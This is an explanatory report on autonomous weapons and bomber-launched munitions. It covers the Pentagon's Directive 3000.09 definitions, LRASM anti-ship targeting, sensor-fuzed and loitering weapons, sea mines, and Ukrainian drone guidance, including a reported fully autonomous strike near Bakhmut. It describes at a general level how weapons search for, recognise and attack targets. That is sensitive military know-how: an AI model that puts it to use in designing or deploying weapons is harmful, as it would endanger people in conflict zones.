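# Autonomous weapons and bomber fleets: how targeting and release are set in software, and what can go wrong

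## What an autonomous weapon is, and where bombers come in

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack a target without further action by an operator. Missiles, drones and pilotless jets can all fit that description, as can some of the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. In each case, people set the software before the mission to determine how the weapon will search, what it will recognise as a target and when it will strike. Bombers are relevant because crewed bombers release many of the weapons that find their own way to a target, and because air forces have begun to buy uncrewed aircraft that will carry weapons.

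The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) gives a widely quoted definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2012 text said "a human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the missing word. The change matters little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. A bigger revision may be coming. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been published,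 so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

### One attack, from search to impact

In an attack on a warship, an aircraft's radar might sweep a stretch of sea and pick up six vessels. Software compares each radar return with stored descriptions and labels one of them a probable enemy frigate. A person or a program then chooses that ship as the target. The aircraft releases a missile, which flies to the area. The missile's seeker, the sensor and processor a weapon uses to find its target, switches on and picks out the ship, and the missile steers into it and explodes.

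The directive uses "select" to mean identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. In the example, this happens when a person or a machine chooses the frigate. The glossary doesn't define "engage", but it defines an unintended engagement in terms of the use of force, which is also what "engage" ordinarily means in the military. In the example, the engagement lasts from release to explosion.

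If an officer looks at a radar picture and chooses a frigate to attack, the missile fired at it is a semi-autonomous weapon, even though nobody steers it. The U.S. Department of Defense lets software in such weapons find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, provided that an operator decides which targets to attack.

Now suppose the crew sent the missile to the same waters with instructions to attack any frigate of that class. The weapon is then autonomous, because no person chose the particular ship it attacks. Selecting a group of targets also counts as an operator's choice, but it has to be a particular group, such as one flotilla or one formation of tanks, rather than a type of ship or a model of tank. If the crew also has a video link and an abort button, the missile becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Someone can stop it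 in time to prevent unacceptable damage, but it will continue if nobody intervenes.

"Fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch are harder to classify, since the crew may never see what the seeker has found. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The label therefore depends partly on where and when the crew releases the missile. The same model could count as semi-autonomous over an empty sea but arguably not in a crowded strait.

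A target may also move after a commander selects it. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Noah Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A commander selected the formation, but the directive doesn't specify whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify this.

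Directive 3000.09 does not cover some weapons, including mines, unguided bombs and munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it does not apply to a bomber dropping plain gravity bombs.

### In, on and out of the loop

Academic writers more often talk about a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after the weapon is activated. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

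The same machine can move between these positions without any change to its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius attack drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Tan cites, that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. By that account, the drone is close to an autonomous weapon but its users run it as a semi-autonomous one. An outsider could not tell how the drone is being run by looking at it, and a change of settings or orders might be enough to switch it from one mode to the other.

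Under the US directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and they can exercise some of that judgment beforehand, when they decide where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. The phrase has no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before fielding.

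### Munition, aircraft, network

Targeting software can sit in the munition, in the aircraft that carries it, or in the network that directs the aircraft. Putting it in the munition is the oldest arrangement. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, and Just Security says it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. When such software is in a missile under a bomber's wing, the crew controls the release but not which target the seeker selects afterwards.

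Software in the aircraft can do more, since an aircraft can search, return to a target or bring its weapons home unused. The US Air Force is buying collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed ones. It awarded contracts for the jets' "mission autonomy" software as well as for the jets themselves (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Buying the software separately should make it easier to replace without changing the airframe.

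The network is the least visible of the three. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, collects reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and helps units tell friend from foe and keep their drones out of each other's way. The nearest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. Software that recommends targets to people but does not carry out attacks itself is called a decision support system.

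Bondar and Mande, in the CSIS paper, argue that this network should itself count as a weapon. They start from the Pentagon's test, which is based on the operator's role and not on what the weapon is made of. They argue that software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and decides when to strike is already selecting targets, and they expect it will soon do so without a person approving each choice. A policy that covered only the drone would therefore leave out the software that makes the lethal decision. Under their definition, an autonomous weapon could be any software agent able to select and engage targets, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". The network would then have to meet the directive's requirements for testing, safeguards and human judgment.

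Tan, writing in the same month and without mentioning CSIS, thinks the existing categories only need updating. The update would set the limits of a "specific target group" and classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Tan also accepts that autonomy may come to depend on a network of connected systems, which could make definitions built around a single weapon harder to apply.

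The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and they differ mainly over the term "weapon system". Directive 3000.09 exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that gives an officer a list of targets probably falls outside it today, however heavily the officer relies on the list. If no officer is involved, the current wording already applies to some extent. A missile that strikes whatever targets the network selects does not qualify as semi-autonomous, because no operator selected them. The CSIS proposal would therefore make the most difference where a person still approves every target, but does so quickly and in reliance on the software.

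### Written rules and trained models

Wherever the software runs, it may follow written rules or use a trained model. A written rule might have the weapon attack a transmitter if its frequency and pulse pattern match an entry in the list and it is inside the permitted area. An engineer can read that rule before the mission and later trace which condition allowed an attack. The rule can still permit a wrong attack. If a neutral country operates a radar of a listed type inside the area, the weapon will follow the rule and hit it, because the rule has no condition about who owns the radar.

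To make a trained model, developers instead collect many labelled pictures of tanks and other things, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The developers can measure how often the model is right on pictures similar to the training set. But because nobody wrote down what a tank looks like, they cannot look up in the code how the model will classify a tank with snow on its hull or a kind of farm vehicle that was not in the pictures, and they may not find out until it does. This makes it harder to meet the U.S. Department of Defense's requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology in a weapon.

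Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether its software selects the target, not on how that software works. A weapon that follows a dozen written rules can therefore be autonomous. A drone that only follows the truck its pilot marked is semi-autonomous, even if it uses an elaborate image recogniser to do so. Designers can also combine written rules with a trained recogniser, for instance by limiting the area and time in which the recogniser can operate.

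### What a bomber fleet is in late 2026

"Bomber fleet" once meant only large crewed aircraft. It can now also include uncrewed jets that carry bombs or missiles, and the small drones that drop explosives on trenches and vehicles in Ukraine. The basic reference on the heavy American aircraft is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), last updated on 31 July.

| Aircraft | Crew on board | State in late 2026 |
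|---|---|---|
| B-52 | Yes | In service since 1955; 76 aircraft; conventional and nuclear weapons |
| B-1B | Yes | In service; 44 aircraft; conventional weapons only |
| B-2 | Two pilots | In service; 19 or 20 stealth aircraft; conventional and nuclear weapons |
| B-21 | Two pilots | In flight testing; first deliveries to a base due in 2027; at least 100 planned |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | None | In production; at least 500 planned by 2032 |
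| Small bomber drones in Ukraine | None | In regular combat use |

The counts are slightly uncertain. GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, also gives 76 B-52s, but one crashed in June, killing eight crew, and it is unclear whether the figure accounts for that. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Plans to Keep B-1s Through 2037, Fly B-2s Longer* lists 19 B-2s, while the Congressional Research Service lists 20. All three older types took part in the American operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Air University, the Air Force's college.

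The B-21 is not yet in service. Cook (2026) reported in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* that a test aircraft released a weapon for the first time in early November. The Air Force has not named the weapon. Only two of six planned test aircraft were flying, and Trevithick (2026), in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon*, thought it ambitious to go from there to operational service within a year.

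No American heavy bomber flies uncrewed, and the B-21 is the only one for which that is a serious question. A 2015 Pentagon audit showed that the Air Force at least wanted the B-21 to have a mode for flying without a pilot, or a way to add that mode quickly, and officials have reportedly said since then that it could fly without one (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*). The debate inside the Air Force, though, was about whether to replace the second pilot with a weapons officer, and in July 2026 the service settled on two pilots (U.S. Air Force, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*).

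Uncrewed strike jets are further along than an uncrewed heavy bomber, but not by as much as the production news might suggest. The first production YFQ-44A, one of the collaborative combat aircraft, left Anduril's Ohio factory in late July 2026. Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, calls it "semi-autonomous", which in a news report may only describe how the aircraft flies. Under Directive 3000.09, whether it is an autonomous weapon would depend on who selects its targets. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports that the Air Force also wants 500 more drones to succeed the MQ-9, its remotely piloted attack drone. These reports cover production and plans, and they are not evidence that any squadron is ready to take the new jets to war.

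### Why armed forces want autonomy

The most pressing reason is that a remotely controlled drone needs a continuous radio link to its operator, which jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can break. Bondar and Mande write in the CSIS paper that most drones that lose this link crash or drift off course.

Drones still need crews. By one account, it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit one target in Ukraine, counting the pilot, sensor operator, engineer and commander. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. An army that wants to fly many more drones at once has to find more crews or give more of the work to software.

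Speed is a related problem because people cannot read every sensor feed or respond to every threat in time. The Pentagon already accepts this for defence. Its directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire at equipment, not people.

Another argument for autonomy is the danger to crews. After Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Bondar and Mande see both a moral and an economic case for sending machines instead of crews.

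They also warn that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. This claim is harder to assess, because elsewhere in the paper they write that no one has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest.

These reasons do not all call for the same amount of autonomy. Remote control already takes the crew out of danger, so crew safety is a reason to use autonomous weapons only where the link is likely to fail. If the link fails in the last seconds of an attack, the drone only needs software that keeps it on the target its pilot has already chosen, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. The case for letting software select the target is strongest where the link fails before anyone has found a target, or where there are too many targets for the available people to examine. A crewed bomber has neither problem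 at the moment of release, because the people who decide are on board and jamming cannot cut them off from the weapons bay. The difficulty comes after release, when a missile may have to fly hundreds of miles towards a target that can move.

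## Bomber-launched weapons that find their own targets

A cruise missile can hit a bridge by flying to stored coordinates, but a ship could be ten miles away by the time the missile arrives. The main American weapon for this problem is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which uses its own sensors to find the ship at the end of its flight. Lockheed Martin builds it on the airframe of JASSM, a stealthy missile for attacking targets on land. The Aviationist's *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX* (2026) describes the differences between the two as mainly internal. Bombers have also dropped weapons that search for vehicles, and can lay mines that stay on the seabed until a ship passes.

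### What people set and what the missile works out

Before take-off, planners give an LRASM a route to an initial point, where its own sensors start to look for the target. The missile also carries a "threat target library", according to *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, a report on the 2024 fiscal year by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The software compares what the sensors pick up with the library's stored descriptions of ships. If a ship's description is poor or missing, the missile may not recognise the ship.

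After release, the missile uses satellite and inertial navigation to fly towards the target area. On the way, a receiver picks up radar signals, which help the missile detect ships. If an unexpected air-defence radar appears, the missile can plan its own way around it, so even the route is only partly fixed. Near the target, an infrared camera in the nose takes over, and the software uses the library to classify what the camera sees. The library also helps the missile hit the ship at its most vulnerable point. *Air Force Discloses B-2 Can Launch Stealth Anti-Ship Missiles In Surprise Announcement* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes this sequence and adds that the camera gives off no radio signals that an enemy could detect and that radio jamming does not affect it.

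People can still intervene during the flight. A data link carries updates to the missile, and several LRASMs can coordinate a joint attack. *B-1 conducts first live-fire test of anti-ship missile* (Rivezzo, 2013) quotes a major in the squadron that tested the missile, who said the link "gives you the chance to fire and change your mind". But the missile doesn't depend on the link. In *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys the missile, lists less dependence on surveillance aircraft, network links and GPS as one of its main advantages. The Navy therefore wanted the missile for conditions in which the link may fail, and the crew could then lose the chance to change their minds.

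Engineers can change much of this behaviour without touching the hardware. BAE Systems, which makes LRASM's radio-frequency sensor, said in November 2026 that it had improved the sensor through software alone (press release published by Naval News as *BAE Systems accelerates delivery of advanced LRASM missile sensors*, 2026). In June, airmen at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas connected a live missile to a B-1B to check new software in both, using a long lead from their own workshop to avoid loading the missile into the weapons bay (Cable, *Dyess Airmen validate pre-flight procedures during LRASM Event Zero*). Two identical-looking missiles could therefore behave differently if one has newer software or a newer library.

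### From a test ship to 500 missiles

On 27 August 2013 a B-1 bomber flew from Dyess to a test range off southern California and released a prototype anti-ship missile. The missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, then switched to autonomous guidance. It detected a moving, unmanned ship 260 feet long, steered towards it and hit it where intended, while an F/A-18 fighter followed to observe. The warhead was inert, according to *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Rivezzo, writing for the Air Force, called it live. DARPA ran the programme with the Office of Naval Research, so its version is probably right.

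The test's main aim was to check how the missile flew and how its sensors and other parts performed. Hitting the ship went beyond that aim and showed that the missile could find a moving ship by itself, which is easier than finding the right ship among several.

In a second test from a B-1B, the crew sent target updates to the missile in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a Lockheed Martin announcement, reported that once the missile was guiding itself, it located the target, confirmed it was the right one and hit it at the intended point. In a later test, a B-1B crew launched two production missiles together against multiple targets at sea (Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile marks another successful flight test*). The B-1B became the first aircraft with an early operational capability for LRASM in 2018.

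Public evidence about the current version, LRASM 1.1, is limited. The Navy fielded it in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. In March 2024, Navy fighters fired four at a moving target at sea. DOT&E concluded that the missile could hit a target under "benign conditions", but said it had too little data to judge whether the missile would be effective in combat. Another firing in July 2024 was meant to measure how much damage the missile does, but the test instruments failed to collect the data.

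The Navy used simulations to cover conditions that are hard to reproduce on a test range. Two flights in 2022 collected data for checking those simulations (DOT&E), and the test office wanted future flights to include more realistic threats to make those checks more meaningful. The office planned to give its full assessment in a classified report. Outsiders can therefore say that LRASM hits ships on a test range, but not how well it distinguishes between ships when an enemy is trying to confuse it.

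The military is buying LRASM in large numbers. According to *LRASM*, an article by Δημητράτος (2026) on a Greek defence site, the Navy announced on 1 December 2026 that it had received its 500th LRASM, and the Air Force plans to buy up to 11,200 LRASMs and JASSMs over the next five to seven years.

More bombers are getting the missile too. On 27 June a B-2 fired one at a decommissioned American ship, the USS Juneau, about 200 nautical miles off Guam. Pacific Air Forces' announcement, *U.S. Airmen and Sailors Conduct B-2 LRASM Live-Fire Sinking Exercise*, was the first public sign that the B-2 could carry it. American and allied forces hit the same ship with several other weapons, and a Japanese submarine's torpedo appears to have sunk it. The exercise shows that the B-2 can launch the missile, but it was a weak test of target recognition. The Air Force is also fitting LRASM to the B-52, and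 Newdick (2026), in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles*, expects the B-21 to follow.

The next variant, C-3, will have a larger library, roughly double the range and a data link that works beyond the horizon. The Navy had planned an early operational capability by the end of September 2026, but in December Δημητράτος still described the variant as under development.

### How far a ship can get

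The longer a missile flies, the more ships it may have to tell apart. LRASM's exact range is secret, though reports put it at 200 to 300 miles. A missile flying 300 nautical miles at 500 knots takes 36 minutes to arrive. In that time, a warship moving at 20 knots can travel 12 nautical miles, so it could be anywhere within 12 nautical miles of where it was at launch. That is an area of about 450 square nautical miles. If there is one other ship for every 100 square nautical miles, the area also contains four or five ships that nobody meant to attack.

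The area grows with the square of the time. If the range doubles to 600 nautical miles, as it roughly will with the C-3, the flight takes 72 minutes and the warship can travel 24 nautical miles. The circle is four times as large, at about 1,800 square nautical miles, and contains 18 other ships. A longer-range missile therefore needs better recognition or more recent information to be as safe as the older one.

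A data link can send the missile a newer position for the warship during flight. If that position is sent ten minutes before the missile arrives, the warship can move only a little over three nautical miles, so the circle shrinks to about 35 square nautical miles and usually contains no other ship. The circle starts growing when someone last sees the warship, which may be well before the bomber releases the missile. If the sighting is already 20 minutes old at release, the circle covers about 1,100 square nautical miles by the time the missile arrives and contains 11 other ships.

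These figures are illustrative. Ships often hold a steady course, which leaves much less sea to search. They also bunch together in shipping lanes and near ports, so the true number of bystanders could be nearly zero or far more than five. The missile can stop searching when it finds a ship that matches, so it may not examine every ship in the circle, but each one it does examine adds another chance of a recognition error.

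### The dispute over "semi-autonomous"

In 2013 DARPA said the LRASM programme aimed to produce an "autonomous" missile. The Navy and the Air Force now call the missile semi-autonomous. NAVAIR says its "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" let it find specific targets from less precise information. Cable, writing for the Air Force, also calls it semi-autonomous but mentions its "self-directed sensing".

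The New York Times reported in November 2014 that the missile cut contact with its operators halfway through the 2013 flight and then decided which of three ships to attack. DARPA's announcement mentions only one ship. The physicist Mark Gubrud, an opponent of autonomous weapons, argued in 2015 that a missile that has to distinguish its target from other ships is making the decision itself, even if its operators had a particular ship in mind.

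The best defence of the Navy's label is that a missile sent after a particular destroyer only has to find a target that an officer has already selected. Official descriptions are consistent with this. Rivezzo wrote that LRASM can destroy "specific targets within a group of ships", and DOT&E refers to sensors that locate and identify "the target", as if someone had already selected one. Even a missile that selected the largest ship in a flotilla could be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, as long as an officer had selected the flotilla.

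This defence works only if the missile can recognise the ship the officer chose. An infrared camera can presumably tell a destroyer from a tanker more easily than from another destroyer of the same class. If the software can identify only the class, the missile may attack the first ship of that class it finds, so the officer's choice of a particular ship would make little difference when others of its class are nearby. The directive's rule for "fire and forget" missiles doesn't help much either, because it depends on keeping other ships out of the seeker's view, and LRASM is marketed partly on its ability to pick one ship out of a group.

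Δημητράτος writes that the LRASM can autonomously locate the most powerful enemy ships and strike them where they are most vulnerable. That goes well beyond the Navy's description of the missile, and the article is second-hand. If a crew sent an LRASM to a stretch of sea with orders to attack the most powerful warship there, it would be an autonomous weapon under the directive. The C-3 may add to the confusion about what the missile does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* credits the C-3's AI with helping to distinguish targets and coordinate attacks, and either task could involve choosing which ship a missile hits.

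Whether LRASM is semi-autonomous seems to depend as much on the instructions a crew gives it as on its design. The critics were right that its software can choose among ships, but crews don't necessarily leave that choice to it. The label matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's senior review.

### Weapons that search for vehicles

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a cluster bomb of about 1,000 pounds, recognizes targets much more crudely and searches a much smaller area. The casing opens in the air and scatters ten cylinders, which descend on parachutes. Each cylinder then fires a small rocket to make itself spin, and throws out four disc-shaped warheads, for a total of 40. As a disc spins, its sensor sweeps the ground for a vehicle's heat. Later versions also use a laser to check the object's height and outline. If the readings match a vehicle, the disc fires a metal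 slug down through the roof. If the disc finds no target within seconds, it should destroy itself.

The weapon's first combat use was on 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when a B-52 dropped six of the bombs on a column of Iraqi tanks. The crew chose the column, but the discs' sensors determined which vehicles were hit. Used this way, the weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous under today's directive, because the crew chose a specific group of targets.

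One bomb covers an area of roughly 500 by 1,200 feet, or about 14 acres. Its sensors respond to objects with the shape and heat of a vehicle, but they can't determine whose vehicle it is. A bus in a column of tanks could set off a warhead just as a tank could. The bus's safety depends on the crew knowing what is on those 14 acres, and on there being very little time for anything else to drive into them. The self-destruct feature is meant to protect people who come along later, but it has not always worked. In Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition dropped the weapon in 2015, Human Rights Watch found cylinders that had landed with warheads still attached. Textron, the manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapon.

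In the late 1990s the US Air Force and Army began to explore a small missile, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), that would have searched far more ground. It weighed about 100 pounds and could be launched from a bomber. It would have flown at 750 feet and about 200 knots for up to half an hour, using a laser to measure the three-dimensional shapes of objects below. Its software would have compared these with stored shapes, chosen the highest-priority target and set the warhead to suit it.

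LOCAAS had a planned search area of 25 square nautical miles, about 1,500 times the area that one Sensor Fuzed Weapon covers. No bomber crew could know what every vehicle in an area that size was doing. The crew's knowledge would therefore have offered much less protection against hitting the wrong vehicle than it does with the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and LOCAAS would have relied far more on its stored shapes to avoid such mistakes. LOCAAS would have met the Pentagon's later definition of an autonomous weapon if it had worked as designed, because its software chose the individual target.

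The missile appealed to planners because it was cheap. They expected each one to cost about $30,000 if they bought 12,000, which would have let a few aircraft search a large battlefield at once. The Pentagon cancelled the programme after spending about $150 million.

### Mines that wait for a ship

Bombers can also lay sea mines. Most of the US Navy's Quickstrike mines are ordinary bombs with a detection device in place of the usual fuze. They sink to the bottom in shallow water, where the device measures changes in magnetism, vibration or water pressure. When the readings resemble those of a passing ship, the mine explodes. Before the flight, people can set the mine's sensitivity, how long it waits before becoming active and when it switches itself off. A version with wings can glide about 40 miles, so the bomber no longer has to fly over the water it is mining.

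A mine doesn't travel in search of a target, and it affects only the water close to it. The risk comes from the long wait, because a ship that passes two months later may have no connection with the enemy the bomber crew intended to hit. Timers can reduce this risk. When American aircraft mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong in May 1972, the mines stayed inactive for three days to give foreign ships time to leave.

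Target recognition can also fail when no ship is present. On 4 August 1972 a solar storm disturbed the Earth's magnetic field, and American aircrews saw about two dozen mines off North Vietnam explode within roughly half a minute. The mines were designed to respond to magnetic changes, and the Navy concluded that the storm had probably set them off.

Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, even though no person chooses which ship a mine attacks. Mines are also the hardest of these weapons to call off.

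| Weapon | What its sensors look for | Area covered | Time after release | Can people call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRASM | Ships that match stored descriptions | Not public; up to about 450 square nautical miles in the example above | About half an hour | They can send new target data while the link works |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | The heat and outline of a vehicle | About 14 acres per bomb | Seconds | No, but unused warheads should destroy themselves |
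| LOCAAS (cancelled) | Vehicles and other objects that match stored shapes | 25 square nautical miles | Up to half an hour | The design did not depend on further orders |
| Air-laid mine | Magnetism, vibration or pressure | The water around the mine | Days to months, or longer | Usually not; a timer may switch it off, or someone has to clear it |

The lack of recall matters less for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon than for the others, because little can change on the ground in a few seconds. An LRASM can be in flight for half an hour, long enough for a ferry to leave port and enter its search area. Someone who notices the ferry can send the missile a new target position if the data link is working. If the link is down, the ferry's safety depends on whether the missile can distinguish it from a warship.

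## Attack drones that carry on after the link is cut

Jamming in Ukraine cuts the radio links of small attack drones every day, so the war provides the best evidence yet of what these weapons do after their operators lose contact with them. Usually the drone's software only finishes an attack that a pilot has begun. In a few reported cases, people sent drones towards an area and left the software to find a target there. News reports tend to call all of these "AI drones", so readers can't tell whether a person or the software picked the target.

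### Finishing an attack the pilot began

A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching the picture from its camera. When a truck comes into view, the pilot marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming cuts the link, or the drone drops behind a hill, the software keeps steering until the drone hits the truck. This is called terminal guidance, and it makes jamming almost useless in the last part of an attack.

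The software can be very simple. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, every version of the Molniya in mass production has basic terminal guidance. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. The Molniya is a small attack drone made of foam and plywood. Russian volunteers first built it in garages, and the state later paid to mass-produce it. The first ones reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

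Image tracking can also lose its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A member of a Ukrainian drone unit that had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and worked poorly against vehicles on uneven ground.

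A drone that works this way is semi-autonomous, and it flies without the pilot's control only briefly. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies on for 18 seconds. If someone walked up to the truck in that time, the pilot could not call off the attack, but the drone isn't meant to look for another truck.

Outsiders often can't tell from a video whether a person or software was steering a drone. One Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But when Lancets reportedly hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like human control than software.

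### Operation Spiderweb

The best-known attack on a bomber fleet in this war relied mainly on drone pilots. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, struck Russian bombers at four airfields, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Lorries had carried the drones close to the bases in wooden cabins with roofs that opened by remote control. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the SBU used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. The pilots controlled them through Russia's mobile phone network. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those.

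A few days later the SBU said that the drones had combined manual control with artificial intelligence. It said some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route under software control, and detonated their warheads when they reached a designated target. The SBU did not say how many drones did this or how many of them hit anything. The videos it released can't establish either number, because a drone that loses its link also stops sending video.

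If the SBU's account is right, these drones were semi-autonomous too, and they may not have needed to recognise much, because a parked bomber, unlike a truck or a warship, will usually still be in the same place when the drone arrives. The press has reported that Ukrainian developers trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum, which suggests a more capable recogniser that could find the weak points of each model. It might also have had to cope with decoys on Russian airfields. But pilots can study pictures of weak points too, and public evidence doesn't show whether people or software did the aiming.

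### How many drones have it, and how often they hit

There appears to be no reliable public figure for the share of drones with automatic guidance. Most of the percentages that circulate measure something else. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones make 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including those a pilot steers all the way to the target.

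Much of Ukraine's force seems to have dealt with jamming in a different way, with fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable instead of using radio. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Nobody can jam a cable, so these drones need terminal guidance much less. But the cable adds weight and limits range, so guidance software is still useful on longer flights.

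Automatic guidance seems to be spreading. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on small Ukrainian quadcopters and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, says the longer-range drones fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, but the hit rate can't be calculated without the number of drones launched.

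Hit-rate figures are estimates or promotional claims, not results of controlled trials. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation near the target raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from 5–10 to fewer than two. A guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 and reportedly raises the success rate by up to four times. More than 30 Ukrainian formations are said to have it.

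Gains of that size are possible, but they depend on how often jamming breaks the link. Suppose a pilot hits 60 per cent of marked targets when the link holds and none when it breaks, and the software is as accurate as the pilot. If jamming breaks the link in three-quarters of attacks, 15 per cent succeed without the software and 60 per cent succeed with it, a fourfold gain. If jamming breaks the link in a fifth of attacks, the success rate rises from 48 to 60 per cent, a gain of a quarter. Under these assumptions, if the link fails in a share *j* of attacks, the software multiplies the number of hits by 1/(1 − *j*). The same $50 module could therefore multiply hits several times over in one sector of the front and add few in another.

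None of these figures measures how well software chooses targets. Another CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian AI improves particular functions, such as recognising or tracking a target, but typically doesn't find, select and attack a target independently.

### Sent to search: the test near Bakhmut

A drone that searches for its own target needs a description of what to attack, because no pilot will mark the target. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky who examines captured Russian drones, has said that a drone could be told to find a railway, follow it to a train, and attack the locomotive. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026) quotes his remarks from a Ukrainian outlet. The article appeared on RT, a Russian state broadcaster with an interest in presenting Russia as ahead,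 so its selection of quotations calls for some caution.

The earliest such attack that anyone on the launching side has described publicly was Ukrainian. New Scientist reported it on 10 June 2026, according to an Oxford Internet Institute notice, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut, set to attack whatever they found in an area. The drones had no link and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

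People then flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Later accounts sound more exact. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) gives two dead soldiers, though it adds "if true", and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) gives at least two.

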